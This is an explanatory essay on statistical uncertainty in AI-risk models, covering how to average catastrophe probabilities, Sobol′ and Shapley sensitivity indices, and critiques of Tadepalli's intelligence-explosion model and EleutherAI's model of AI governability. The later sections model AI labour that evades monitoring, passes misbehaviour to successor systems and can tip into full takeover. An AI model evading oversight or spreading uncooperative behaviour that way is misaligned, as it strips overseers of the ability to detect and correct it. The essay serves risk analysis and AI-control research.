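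Martin and colleagues hope that models of this kind will help people estimate the value of policies to reduce the risk. The inputs they describe are probabilities of premises and weights on arguments, and none represents a policy. A user can lower the probability of premise 3 and see the total fall, but has to judge separately whether any action could lower that probability by as much.

### Which average is the probability?

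Froolow's 1.6% attracted the most criticism because it is a geometric mean. Suppose two settings are equally likely, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% in one and 40% in the other. The arithmetic mean, found by adding the risks and dividing by two, is 20%. The geometric mean, found by multiplying them and taking the square root, is 2%. People who agree about everything in the model could therefore report answers that differ by a factor of ten because they used different means.

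The arithmetic mean is the probability of the event. In 2,000 worlds, with 1,000 of each kind, catastrophe occurs on average in one of the first thousand and 400 of the second, or 20% of the total. Each run of a chain model ends with a probability instead of a good or bad outcome, so the counting procedure can label the run a catastrophe at random with that probability. Over many runs, the share labeled catastrophes approaches the arithmetic mean. An insurer who based its premium on the 2% figure would pay out about ten times what it collected.

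The plain geometric mean also produces probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the two-setting example, it gives 2% for catastrophe and 77% for avoiding it, the latter from chances of 99.9% and 60%. Froolow avoided this by taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and converting the result back into a probability. This gives 2.5% for catastrophe and 97.5% for its absence, which add up to 100%, but 2.5% is still far below the 20% of worlds in which the catastrophe happens.

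The essay's results show the problem. About 5% of the runs have a risk of at least 50%, so those runs alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than the 1.6% reported for all the runs together. The arithmetic mean of the risk across all the runs is 9.6%.

One of Froolow's two replies is that the inputs are forecasts, and there are good reasons to pool forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. An arithmetic mean of probabilities hardly distinguishes an answer of 99% from one of 99.99%, although the odds are about a hundred times higher in the second. Froolow called this preference for the geometric mean weak.

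Froolow cares more about another reply, that no average can replace the full distribution. A homeowner might hear that houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance of catching fire each year and that all others have a 1% chance. The average risk is a poor guide to what to do. The homeowner would do better to find out who wired the house, and then either replace the wiring or stop worrying. Likewise, Froolow argues that funders should put more effort into learning whether the risk from AI is high or low, and prepare a strategy for each case.

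The point about distributions is sound, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. The argument from pooling is also weaker than it looks, because it applies when several people estimate the same quantity. The essay instead treats each run as a world that people might live in and reports the share of those worlds that are safe. Pooling also requires choosing when to take the average, and Froolow's survey gives very different results depending on that choice.

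| Procedure | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers for each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average the totals | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Mix answers from different people at random, then average the totals | 1.6% | 9.6% |

The geometric mean can be 18.7% or 2.3% even when answers aren't mixed between people, and the case for pooling odds doesn't establish which is right. The arithmetic results are easier to interpret. Averaging each step first and mixing the answers at random give nearly the same figure, as theory predicts. Keeping each person's answers together gives 17.3%, mainly because people who gave a high answer for one step tended to give high answers for others. Whether to keep that correlation depends on whether it reflects a real connection between the steps or only people's general optimism or pessimism.

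To test the effect of uncertainty, Martin and colleagues started from Carlsmith's six probabilities and gradually widened the distribution around each one. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the arithmetic mean hardly changed. For independent quantities, the mean of a product equals the product of the means, so uncertainty that leaves each mean unchanged can't change the overall mean. They conclude that the fall in risk is an illusion. If the chain instead lists six problems that people must solve to avoid catastrophe, the same widening raises the median risk.

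The original work on alien civilisations doesn't have this problem, because it estimates a different quantity, the probability that humanity is alone. Each run produces a number of civilisations, and the probability is the share of runs in which that number is below one. Martin and colleagues explain that widening the distributions does increase that share, even if the average number of civilisations stays the same.

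## Dividing the uncertainty in an outcome among the parameters

Comparing good runs with bad ones can rank parameters, but it can miss those that matter only in combination. Variance-based sensitivity analysis detects them by dividing the variance of the outcome across an ensemble, a measure of how widely the runs spread, among the parameters and their combinations. These shares are called Sobol′ indices, after the mathematician who developed them. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) sets out the theory and a way to estimate the indices.

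### From a scatter of runs to a share of variance

Suppose an analyst plots the outcome of every run of the leakage, growth and monitoring model, with leakage on the horizontal axis, and cuts the plot into narrow vertical strips. Within a strip, leakage is nearly constant while growth and monitoring vary freely. The average outcome in the strip is the best prediction for someone who knows only leakage. If the averages differ a lot from strip to strip, leakage matters. *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a software package for these calculations, introduces the method with the same picture.

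Write Y for the outcome, Xᵢ for one parameter and E for an average. The variance of the outcome has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)].

The first part is the variance of the strip averages, and the second is the average variance left inside the strips. Dividing the first part by the whole gives the first-order index:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

This is the share of the variance that Xᵢ explains by itself. It is also the share an analyst can expect to remove by learning Xᵢ exactly.

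The total-effect index comes from the opposite experiment, in which the analyst learns every parameter except Xᵢ. Any variance that remains must come from Xᵢ, either by itself or in combination with others:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

If the inputs are independent, Tᵢ is at least as large as Sᵢ, and the gap between them is the share that comes from interactions involving Xᵢ. The first-order indices add up to 100% if there are no interactions and to less otherwise. The total-effect indices can add up to more than 100%, because each interaction counts once for every parameter in it.

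The two agencies that each pick a safety protocol at random, and fail if their choices differ, are an extreme case. Knowing one agency's choice leaves the chance of failure at 50%, so both first-order indices are zero. Both total-effect indices are 100%, because all the uncertainty about failure remains until the analyst knows both choices.

Sobol′ warns that ranking parameters by first-order indices is insufficient when those indices add up to much less than 100%. The total-effect index is a safer guide to which parameters an analyst can ignore. Sobol′ proves that if the analyst fixes a parameter at a random point in its range, there is at least a 50% chance that the error, as a share of the outcome's variance, is less than three times that parameter's total-effect index.

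### What a threshold does to the small example

The margin, ln L + ln G − ln M, is a sum of independent terms, so each parameter's index is its share of the total variance. Leakage contributes 1.44 of the total variance of 1.78, growth 0.25 and monitoring 0.09. The first-order indices are therefore 81%, 14% and 5%. They add up to 100%, and the total-effect indices are the same.

The yes-or-no outcome is 1 for failure and 0 for control. Failure has a probability of 0.6463, so the variance is 0.6463 × 0.3537 = 0.2286. One of Sobol′'s theorems gives leakage's share of this variance from pairs of runs that have the same leakage but separately drawn values of growth and monitoring. Both runs fail in a fraction 0.5533 of these pairs. If the two outcomes were unrelated, the fraction would be 0.6463² = 0.4177. The difference, 0.1356, is the variance of the strip averages, and dividing it by 0.2286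 gives 59%. The same calculation for the other parameters, and for pairs that share everything except one parameter, gives the rest of the table.

| Parameter | Share of the margin's variance | First-order index for failure | Total-effect index for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage L | 81% | 59% | 88% |
| Growth G | 14% | 9% | 35% |
| Monitoring M | 5% | 3% | 21% |

The first-order indices for failure add up to 71%, so interactions account for the other 29%. About half of that 29% comes from all three parameters acting together, and most of the rest comes from the interaction between leakage and growth.

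The threshold creates these interactions. Doubling monitoring always lowers the margin by 0.69, but whether that prevents failure depends on the other parameters. With growth at 1, doubling monitoring from 1 to 2 prevents failure if leakage is 1.65. If leakage is 5, control fails at both levels of monitoring, and if leakage is 0.5, it holds at both.

For this reason, monitoring looks negligible on one index and important on the other. Learning only the value of monitoring would remove 3% of the uncertainty about failure, but 21% would remain if only leakage and growth were known.

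Rare outcomes depend even more on combinations, because a rare failure usually needs several parameters to be bad at once. Learning the value of one parameter therefore removes less of the uncertainty. If failure required L × G to exceed 37 times M, for example, only about 1% of draws would fail. The first-order indices would then be about 38% for leakage, 1% for growth and less than 1% for monitoring, leaving about 60% to interactions.

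### The cost in runs

As with the strips, the analyst could estimate an index by picking 1,000 values of leakage and running the model 1,000 times at each, but that would take a million runs for one parameter. Using pairs of runs with shared inputs takes far fewer runs, and the usual scheme, from Saltelli and colleagues' *Variance based sensitivity analysis of model output* (2010), uses most of them twice.

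The analyst draws two independent tables of settings, A and B. Each has N rows, one per run, and k columns, one per input. For each input i, the analyst makes a copy of A, called Aᵢ, and replaces column i with the same column from B. Each row of Aᵢ then differs from the matching row of A in input i alone, and shares only input i with the matching row of B. Writing f for the model's output, the estimates are

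Sᵢ ≈ average of f(B) × [f(Aᵢ) − f(A)] / Var(Y)

Tᵢ ≈ average of [f(A) − f(Aᵢ)]² / (2 × Var(Y)).

The model runs N times on A, N times on B and N times on each of the k copies, for a total of N(k + 2) runs. With N = 1,000, the small example takes 5,000 runs and a model with six inputs takes 8,000. Estimating every interaction separately would be far more work, because six inputs have 63 possible groupings and ten have 1,023. Most analysts therefore compute only two indices per input.

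When the outcome is yes or no, the squared difference in the formula for Tᵢ is 1 if redrawing input i flips the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. In the small example, redrawing monitoring flips the outcome in 9.5% of rows. Tᵢ for monitoring is half of that divided by the variance of 0.2286, which is 21%, as in the table.

Even N(k + 2) runs may be too many for a slow model. Morris screening needs fewer runs to find which inputs clearly matter and which the analyst can drop. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* describes a version in which the analyst starts at a random setting, takes one step in each input in turn, and repeats this from new random starting points. The average size of the change in the output when an input is stepped, ignoring sign, measures that input's importance. If the changes vary a lot between starting points, the input has a curved effect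 or interacts with others.

Screening a model with 14 inputs from 20 starting points takes 20 × 15 = 300 runs, compared with 16,000 for the full scheme at N = 1,000. If each run takes an hour, screening takes less than two weeks and the full scheme nearly two years. Screening is enough when the analyst only needs to shorten a long list of inputs, but it doesn't give shares of variance. It also works badly on yes-or-no outcomes. In the small example, redrawing monitoring 20 times would change the outcome only about twice, which is too few to rank monitoring reliably, so the analyst should screen on the margin instead.

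Another option is an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that the analyst fits to a limited number of real runs and then samples freely. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Sobol' indices when the analyst can do enough runs to build an accurate emulator, and illustrates them with 1,000 runs of a model of material strength. However, an emulator may smooth over a sharp threshold, where accuracy matters most in a model of AI catastrophe.

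### Efficiency, capability and an intelligence explosion

Tadepalli attributes 45% of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion to efficiency progress, and this figure is a first-order index. In the model behind it, more capable AI speeds up AI research by doing a larger share of the research tasks, and more efficient AI speeds it up by producing more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do.

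A software-driven intelligence explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

Tadepalli measures each requirement with a returns ratio, which is the number of times a quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For efficiency, the quantity is the supply of AI research labour. For capability, it is the most research that people and AI could do together if AI labour were unlimited. A ratio above 1 means that each doubling of effort more than pays for the next one. Both ratios must exceed 1 for an explosion:

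efficiency returns = efficiency growth / research labour growth

capability returns = (tail index × software share × time-horizon growth) / [(1 − substitution elasticity) × research labour growth].

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The tail index describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer, so it determines how much a longer horizon raises the share of work that is automated. The substitution elasticity measures how far progress on some research tasks can make up for a lack of it on others. Growth rates in the table are in log points per year, so 0.92 corresponds to growth by a factor of 2.5 a year.

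| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | lognormal | 45% |
| Research labour growth | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | log-uniform | 11% |
| Tail index | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | log-uniform | 2% |
| Substitution elasticity | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | uniform | 2% |
| Software share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | uniform | 1% |
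| Time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | lognormal | 0% |

A uniform distribution makes every value in a range equally likely, and a log-uniform one does the same for the value's logarithm. At the baseline, efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45, so the central setting only just produces an explosion. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. Both hold in 49% of draws, and these are the ones that end in an explosion. Median capability returns are 2.01, lower than at the baseline, because the baseline values of the tail index and the elasticity are towards the high end of their ranges.

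Inputs tend to have larger sensitivity indices when they affect the condition with the lower ratio, which is efficiency in 80% of draws. The tail index affects only capability, so it can't change the outcome when efficiency has already ruled out an explosion. It therefore explains much less of the variance than research labour growth does, even though it varies by a factor of 3.6 and research labour growth by a factor of only 1.8.

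The six first-order indices add up to 61%, so interactions account for the other 39% of the variance. Tadepalli doesn't report total-effect indices, but the one for efficiency growth can be calculated from the published results. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance, so the total-effect index of efficiency growth is 76%. The published figure of 45% leaves out interactions and therefore understates how much efficiency growth contributes to the uncertainty.

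Tadepalli calls for better measures of efficiency progress because its rate accounts for 45% of the variance in whether the model produces an explosion, and also for measuring how that progress responds to research effort. In the model, the share of explosions rises from 0% among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% among the fastest fifth. Someone who knew the rate exactly would still be, on average, as unsure about the outcome as about an event with a 16% or 84% chance.

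The ranking's reliability depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters. The range for efficiency growth pools four estimates. The estimate from the falling price of running AI models is 1.17 and gets half the weight. The estimates from the computing power needed to train language models and image classifiers are 0.99 and 0.92. The last estimate, 0.09, includes only the training improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing power.

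Tadepalli averages the four sources' rates and, separately, their reported uncertainties. This leaves out the disagreement between the sources, and the resulting distribution gives almost no probability to a rate of 0.09. Drawing from the four sources in proportion to their weights would hardly change how often the efficiency condition holds (57% of draws instead of 56%), but it would widen the distribution and make efficiency growth an even larger driver.

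Research labour growth is a more serious problem for the ranking. Its range is built around staff growth at frontier AI companies. The upper end comes from an estimate that also counts computing power for experiments, and the lower end mirrors the upper. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points, which is far below the range. That figure may be less relevant to frontier research, but a log-uniform range from 0.21 to 1.15 would probably put research labour growth first in the ranking, because only the ratio of the two growth rates matters for the efficiency condition.

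The evidence itself may also be biased. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), existing estimates of the returns to AI research come from a period when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high computing power but fairly small ones at low computing power. If this biases most estimates of efficiency growth in the same direction, the whole distribution is shifted, and no index calculated from it would reveal the error.

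These problems give more reason to measure efficiency progress, although they cast doubt on the 45% figure that Tadepalli uses to argue for doing so. They also suggest measuring research inputs just as carefully, since returns are hard to estimate from even an accurate rate of efficiency progress if nobody knows how much research effort produced it.

### When inputs move together

Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources, but at least two of them may not be independent. The software share comes from an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and one check on it relies on the same study of language-model training as the efficiency estimate. If algorithms have improved faster than that study found, both inputs are probably too low. Filtering an ensemble can also make inputs correlated, as in the small example.

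The indices lose their simple meaning when the parameters are correlated. Suppose the logarithms of leakage and growth have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because careless developers let in more unwanted behaviour and also do less to stop it spreading. The variance of the margin then rises from 1.78 to 2.38, and its indices become the following.

| Parameter | First-order index | Total-effect index | Shapley effect |
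|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage L | 88% | 45% | 67% |
| Growth G | 51% | 8% | 29% |
| Monitoring M | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The first-order indices add up to 143%, although the margin has no interactions. Knowing the value of leakage now also gives some information about growth, so the uncertainty they share is counted in both first-order indices. The total-effect indices leave it out for both parameters, because someone who knows growth already knows something about leakage. As a result, leakage's total effect is about half its first-order effect, and the difference between the two no longer measures interactions.

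Shapley effects are one way to fix this. They are based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's earnings fairly among its members. The analyst imagines learning the parameters one by one, records how much extra variance each explains, and averages over every possible order. Leakage explains 88% of the variance if it comes before growth and 45% if it comes after, so its Shapley effect is 67%. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* explains that the effects are never negative and always add up to 100%, even when the inputs are correlated.

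*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) extends the method to failure events, where the outcome is whether a quantity crosses a threshold. The inputs in the original small example are independent, so the method splits each interaction equally among the parameters involved. Leakage then accounts for about 71% of the uncertainty about failure, growth for 19% and monitoring for 9%.

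The number of possible orders grows from six with three inputs to 720 with six, so analysts with many inputs usually sample some of the orders or use an emulator. A Shapley effect also combines an input's own effect, its interactions with other inputs, and its statistical dependence on them. If two inputs determine each other exactly, they have the same Shapley effect, even when the model's equations use only one of them.

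## Drivers and levers: why the largest uncertainty need not be the best thing to change

Shapley effects and Sobol′ indices do not measure what would happen if someone deliberately changed a parameter. An analyst who wants to base advice on a ranking therefore has to separate the drivers from the levers, which are the parameters that some actor can change.

In the small example, leakage L accounts for 81% of the variance of the margin and monitoring M for only 5%. Suppose a regulator can triple monitoring by paying for more audits, while developers can cut leakage by only 10%. Tripling M lowers the mean of the margin by ln 3, or 1.10, from 0.50 to −0.60. The standard deviation stays at 1.33, so the probability of failure drops from 65% to 33%. Cutting L by 10% lowers the mean by only 0.11 and the probability of failure to 62%.

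The comparison is deliberately uneven. L and M have elasticities of equal size, so cutting leakage to a third would also reduce failure to 33%, and raising monitoring by 10% would reduce it only to 62%. The two levers differ in how far someone can move them, which a variance share doesn't measure. Tadepalli offers a variance ranking as a guide to policy attention as well as to research, but the ranking doesn't show that a government could slow efficiency growth.

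A variance share also reflects only variation within the prior. The middle 90% of M's prior runs from 0.61 to 1.6, so tripling M from its median of 1 takes it far outside that range. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* describes "factors fixing", in which an analyst simplifies a model by fixing inputs that have little effect on the output anywhere in their uncertainty range. In the small example, an analyst might fix M at 1. That would be a reasonable way to simplify the forecast, but it would remove the more useful lever from the analysis.

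Treating the policy as one more uncertain input doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the regulator triples M. The toss then explains only about 10% of the variance in failure, even though failure is half as likely under one result as under the other. *Multichoice Modeling* (2026) first ranks choices and uncertainties together, scoring each input by its first-order index plus half of every pairwise interaction that involves it. It then compares the distribution of outcomes under different choices, which is the step that helps with a decision. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes a method in which decision-makers list their goals, uncertainties and choices separately before analysts run the model.

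Drivers still matter to someone choosing a lever, because they can determine whether the lever works. If leakage were exactly 1.65, tripling monitoring would cut the probability of failure from 80% to 15%. If leakage were at its 5th or 95th percentile, tripling monitoring would barely change that probability. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) likewise finds that uncertainty matters less to a decision as the expected result moves away from the point where the decision would change.

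### Two pools of AI labour

EleutherAI's model of AI governability (2026) includes leakage, growth and monitoring, as the small example does, but here they affect one another over time. It is used to study whether the AI systems that build the next generation of AI will remain mostly cooperative with human oversight. It measures labour, meaning work on developing AI, in units that make human and AI contributions comparable. Human labour starts at five times AI labour and stays constant while AI labour grows, so the human share eventually becomes negligible.

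AI labour falls into two pools. Uncooperative labour is behaviour that a sufficiently mature later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to produce more misbehaviour in successor systems. Cooperative labour is behaviour that would pass the audit and tends to produce more cooperative behaviour in successors. EleutherAI counts tasks instead of whole systems, so a system that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

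*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes the same process of inheritance as a "misalignment cycle", in which AI agents pass their misalignment on to more capable successors. It also says that human staff review only a small part of what the agents do, usually after other AI agents have reviewed it. The governability model represents this inheritance and review with a few rates.

| Parameter | Meaning | Central value |
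|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Share of cooperative labour's output that accidentally becomes uncooperative | 0.062 |
| Self-propagation | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, relative to cooperative labour | 1 |
| Evasion advantage | What a unit of uncooperative labour adds to evasion, relative to what a unit of cooperative labour adds to monitoring | 2 |
| Long-run observability | Share of misbehaviour that monitoring would document if almost all labour stayed cooperative | 50% |
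| Fix rate | Speed at which developers fix documented misbehaviour, measured against the growth of AI labour | 1.27 |

In each round of production,

uncooperative output = (1 − fixed share) × [leakage × cooperative labour + self-propagation × uncooperative labour].

The fixed share is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both documented and learned to stop. In the long run it equals

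observed share × fix rate / (1 + fix rate).

The observed share depends on how quickly monitoring improves compared with how quickly misbehaviour becomes harder to see. Cooperative labour improves monitoring, while uncooperative labour works against it. AI development also becomes harder to observe as it grows more complex, even if no system is trying to hide anything.

The evidence for the central values varies widely in quality. Company monitoring and simulated audits suggest that 1–5% of AI behaviour is observably uncooperative, and EleutherAI uses 2.5%. It assumes that monitors catch half of uncooperative behaviour, which makes the true share 5%, and then calculates the leakage rate that would keep the share at about that level. The fix rate comes from five reports by Anthropic on its own models, in which known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months. Self-propagation has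 no comparable measurement, and its value of 1 is a starting assumption that neither pool has an advantage.

From these values, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% and stays there. At that point, 25 of every 100 units of AI labour are uncooperative. The 75 cooperative units produce 4.7 units of uncooperative output and the 25 uncooperative units produce another 25, for a total of 29.7. Monitoring documents only 34% of misbehaviour, and developers have fixed 56% of what it documents, so they intercept 19% of the 29.7 units and about 24 remain. Filters discard some of the intercepted work, which lowers total output from 100 units to 96. Since 24 is 25% of 96, the share no longer changes.

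This central path ends far above EleutherAI's 10% threshold for high risk. David Johnston, the model's main author, warns in the companion essay *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* that raising self-propagation by only 3–4% leads to full takeover in the model. Under the model's equations, if the uncooperative share were to reach 50% at the central setting, 49.2% of new output would be uncooperative, so the share would fall back very slowly. With self-propagation at 1.04, 50.1% of new output would be uncooperative, so the share would keep rising.

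### Rescues by luck and by intervention

EleutherAI searches for single changes that would bring the central path below 10%, which is a threshold analysis of the kind described earlier. It finds four:

- leakage falls to about half its central value, or 0.03
- self-propagation falls below 0.7
- monitoring becomes about three times as effective relative to evasion and growing complexity
- the fix rate rises about sixfold.

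Self-propagation needs the smallest proportional change and the fix rate needs the largest. That ranking is of little use to a safety team, which can hire people to fix documented problems but has no known way to cut the self-propagation of uncooperative behaviour by 30%.

The fix rate needs such a large increase because faster fixing has diminishing returns. At the central value, developers have fixed 56% of documented misbehaviour in the long run, and a sixfold increase in the fix rate raises this to only 88%. Even instant fixing would leave the uncooperative share at about 8%, because developers can't fix problems that monitoring hasn't found.

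Changing the initial share of misbehaviour, the leakage from human labour or people's relative skill at monitoring affects only the early years, because the model converges on the same long-run share of misbehaviour as AI labour grows. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model. In that model, people can establish alignment while they control AI reproduction, but it may erode once that control ends. It persists only if aligned systems keep some reproductive advantage, for example because people reward them selectively. The agreement gives limited support to either result, because both models assume that AI traits spread by a kind of natural selection.

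EleutherAI labels the lucky rescues "uncertainty-driven" and those that come from extra investment "intervention-driven". Low leakage and weak self-propagation are uncertainty-driven, while a higher fix rate is intervention-driven. Better monitoring is both, because the same numbers change whether monitoring turns out to be naturally three times as effective or extra work makes it so.

Without this division, a list of thresholds would make a lucky fact about the world look like a policy option. But where to draw the line is partly a modelling choice. EleutherAI classes leakage as luck because it expects monitoring and fixing to capture most of what people could do about it. A developer might also reduce leakage at its source, for instance by changing training tasks that reward cheating. Elsewhere in the post, EleutherAI suggests coping with slow measurement by using older, better-understood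 AI systems for AI development, which could plausibly lower leakage too. The model doesn't estimate what such measures would cost or achieve, because its historical evidence on safety work covers only monitoring and fixing.

### What the ensemble can and can't rank

A change that rescues the central path would help if every other central estimate were right. EleutherAI also represents its uncertainty by drawing seven parameters independently and running the model for each combination. It rejects draws in which observability is currently changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. In 35% of the remaining runs, the uncooperative share ends below 10%. The published results use 260 to 900 draws, so sampling error is only a few percentage points either way.

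The table compares the sampled ranges with the values that would rescue the central path. EleutherAI doesn't report a threshold for long-run observability, but its equations imply about 83%.

| Parameter | Range in the ensemble | Value that rescues the central path |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | 0.006 to 0.95 | below about 0.03 |
| Self-propagation | 0.85 to 1.35 | below 0.7 |
| Evasion advantage | 0.73 to 5.48 | below 0.7, if growing complexity also matters less |
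| Long-run observability | 5% to 95% | above about 83% |
| Present observability | 30% to 90% | none |
| Leakage from human labour | 0.045 to 0.085 | none |
| AI skill at monitoring, relative to people | 1/3 to 3 | none |
| Fix rate | fixed at 1.27 | about 7.6 |

The ensemble never samples self-propagation low enough to rescue the central path. EleutherAI describes its sampling as wide in both directions, but 70% of the range lies above the central value of 1, and about 60% lies above the point where the central path tips into takeover. The ensemble can therefore show how much harm strong self-propagation does, but it provides little evidence of how much very weak self-propagation would help.

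The ensemble's range for the evasion advantage also stops just short of the rescue value, but the ensemble still includes worlds in which monitoring is easy. The monitoring rescue cuts both the evasion advantage and the extra difficulty from growing complexity to a third of their original size. Cutting only the evasion advantage would leave the uncooperative share just under 20%. The ensemble varies the effect of complexity separately, through long-run observability, which is above the 83% threshold in about 23% of draws before any filtering.

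The ensemble can't rank the fix rate as a lever, because the fix rate has the same value in every run and its share of the variance is therefore zero by construction. The threshold analysis shows that a large enough increase in the fix rate would rescue the central path, but a reader who saw only a ranking of the seven sampled parameters might conclude that faster fixing doesn't matter.

Leakage may explain much of the 35% figure. EleutherAI draws 82% of its leakage values evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.006 and 0.22, and the rest between 0.22 and 0.95. The share of all draws below 0.03 is therefore

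0.82 × ln(0.03 / 0.006) / ln(0.22 / 0.006) = 37%.

The closeness of 37% and 35% is only suggestive, because the two sets of runs aren't the same. At the top of the self-propagation range, even the lowest leakage leads to an uncooperative share above 10% if the other parameters have their central values. Some runs with higher leakage end well because monitoring is easy. But the calculation does show that the lower bound on leakage matters a lot. Raising it from 0.006 to 0.02 would put only 14% of draws below 0.03 and would probably reduce the share of good runs.

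The lower bound for leakage is about a tenth of the central estimate, roughly the value if only a tenth of today's misbehaviour could propagate itself. EleutherAI calculates that the uncooperative pool would then end up at about 1.5% of AI labour. The choice of this bound is a judgement about how AI misbehaviour works, and someone who thinks most misbehaviour will remain unable to reproduce has a reason to keep the low values or add even lower ones.

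A fair comparison of the levers would run the same draws once with no intervention and once with each lever applied, such as tripling monitoring or raising the fix rate sixfold. Each lever's score would be the number of percentage points it adds to the share of good runs. EleutherAI reports rescues only for the central path, and these may not carry over to other draws. For example, if leakage is twice the central estimate, even monitoring that documented every instance of misbehaviour would leave the uncooperative share at 10.3%, because at the central fix rate developers never catch up with everything they find. About 31% of the ensemble's draws have leakage at least that high, and in those draws tripling monitoring would usually not be enough without another lever.

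In the main ensemble, leakage and self-propagation stay constant within each run, and none of the seven parameters represents changes in them over time. In reality, uncooperative systems might discover a new way to spread their traits and benefit from it until developers block it. EleutherAI also reruns the ensemble with both rates fluctuating over time, either mildly or with occasional extreme values.

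| Size of fluctuations | Good runs, mild fluctuations | Good runs, occasional extremes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 29% | 25% |
| 40% | 27% | 20% |

Volatility lowers the share of good runs because a temporary improvement adds little lasting safety, while a temporary deterioration can let the uncooperative pool grow large enough to weaken monitoring. In the worst case the share falls by 15 percentage points, a large effect that a ranking of the original parameters would miss. EleutherAI calls the test exploratory and says that a proper treatment would need a model of sudden loss-of-control events, which this one lacks. Still, the result suggests a possible lever that the rescues leave out, the speed at which people can close a newly discovered route.

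### The advice to triple safety investment

EleutherAI concludes that society invests too little in AI safety and suggests, with many caveats, roughly tripling the investment. This figure comes from the monitoring rescue and depends on the assumption that tripling safety investment relative to total spending on AI development would triple monitoring.

EleutherAI considers a different assumption in the same post, where it compares its results with AI 2027, a detailed story about the near future of AI. In one part of the story, developers slow AI progress to about a tenth of its previous pace and, on EleutherAI's reading, increase safety work tenfold. Holding uncooperative labour to just over 10% in that case would take a thirtyfold improvement in both monitoring and fixing. EleutherAI notes that the slowdown and extra safety work would produce roughly that improvement if research output rises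 with the square root of investment. The slowdown would contribute a factor of 10 and the extra investment a factor of about 3.2, which multiply to about 32.

If returns grow with the square root of spending, tripling monitoring takes nine times the spending, and raising the fix rate sixfold takes 36 times. Tripling investment, as advised, would then be far too little for either lever alone.

Using both levers changes the answer again. According to the model's long-run equations, improving monitoring and the fix rate by about 70% each is enough to bring the central path below 10%. With square-root returns, tripling the spending on both would improve each by 73%, so the threefold figure still holds, but for two budgets instead of one. The list of single-parameter rescues omits this combination because each rescue leaves the other lever at its central value.

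These calculations don't show that a threefold increase would be worth its cost. The model assumes that developers never mistake cooperative work for uncooperative work, so extra monitoring causes no false alarms and blocks no useful work. EleutherAI says that this makes the model "not presently well suited" to estimating what control efforts cost. The model also omits the price of audits. A policymaker can use it to estimate how much more monitoring is needed on the central path, but would need cost estimates from elsewhere to choose between monitoring, faster fixing and slower development.

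EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter guide to the model, claims that even simple models can separate the levers that affect the outcome from those that don't. This is reasonable for levers that a model includes and its builders have varied, provided the equations are roughly right. But in *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston calls the model's numerical predictions "not at all robust" and says he puts little weight on them. He is least satisfied with leakage and self-propagation, and the results are very sensitive to both. Current evidence indicates almost no self-propagation, and there are reasons to expect more, but it is unclear how much.

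EleutherAI acknowledges that better evidence could easily overturn its estimates of these two parameters and several others, including observability and the evasion advantage. Treating all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating probably makes the central path look too dangerous, while keeping leakage constant may make it look too safe if more capable systems pursue broader goals that conflict with oversight. The model is least reliable once the uncooperative pool is large, because it leaves out both a stronger human response and direct attempts by uncooperative systems to undermine cooperative ones. The 25% result is more useful as a sign that the central path crosses the danger line than as an estimate of where it would end.

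EleutherAI is more confident in another recommendation, that companies and governments should be able to change course quickly when warning signs appear. This recommendation depends less on the exact parameter values, because observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour. Across all sampled worlds, 35% end well. Among worlds where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, 60% end well, compared with 29% of those where it is higher. The gap is wider if observed misbehaviour is checked when AI labour reaches five times human labour, with shares of 79% and 22%.

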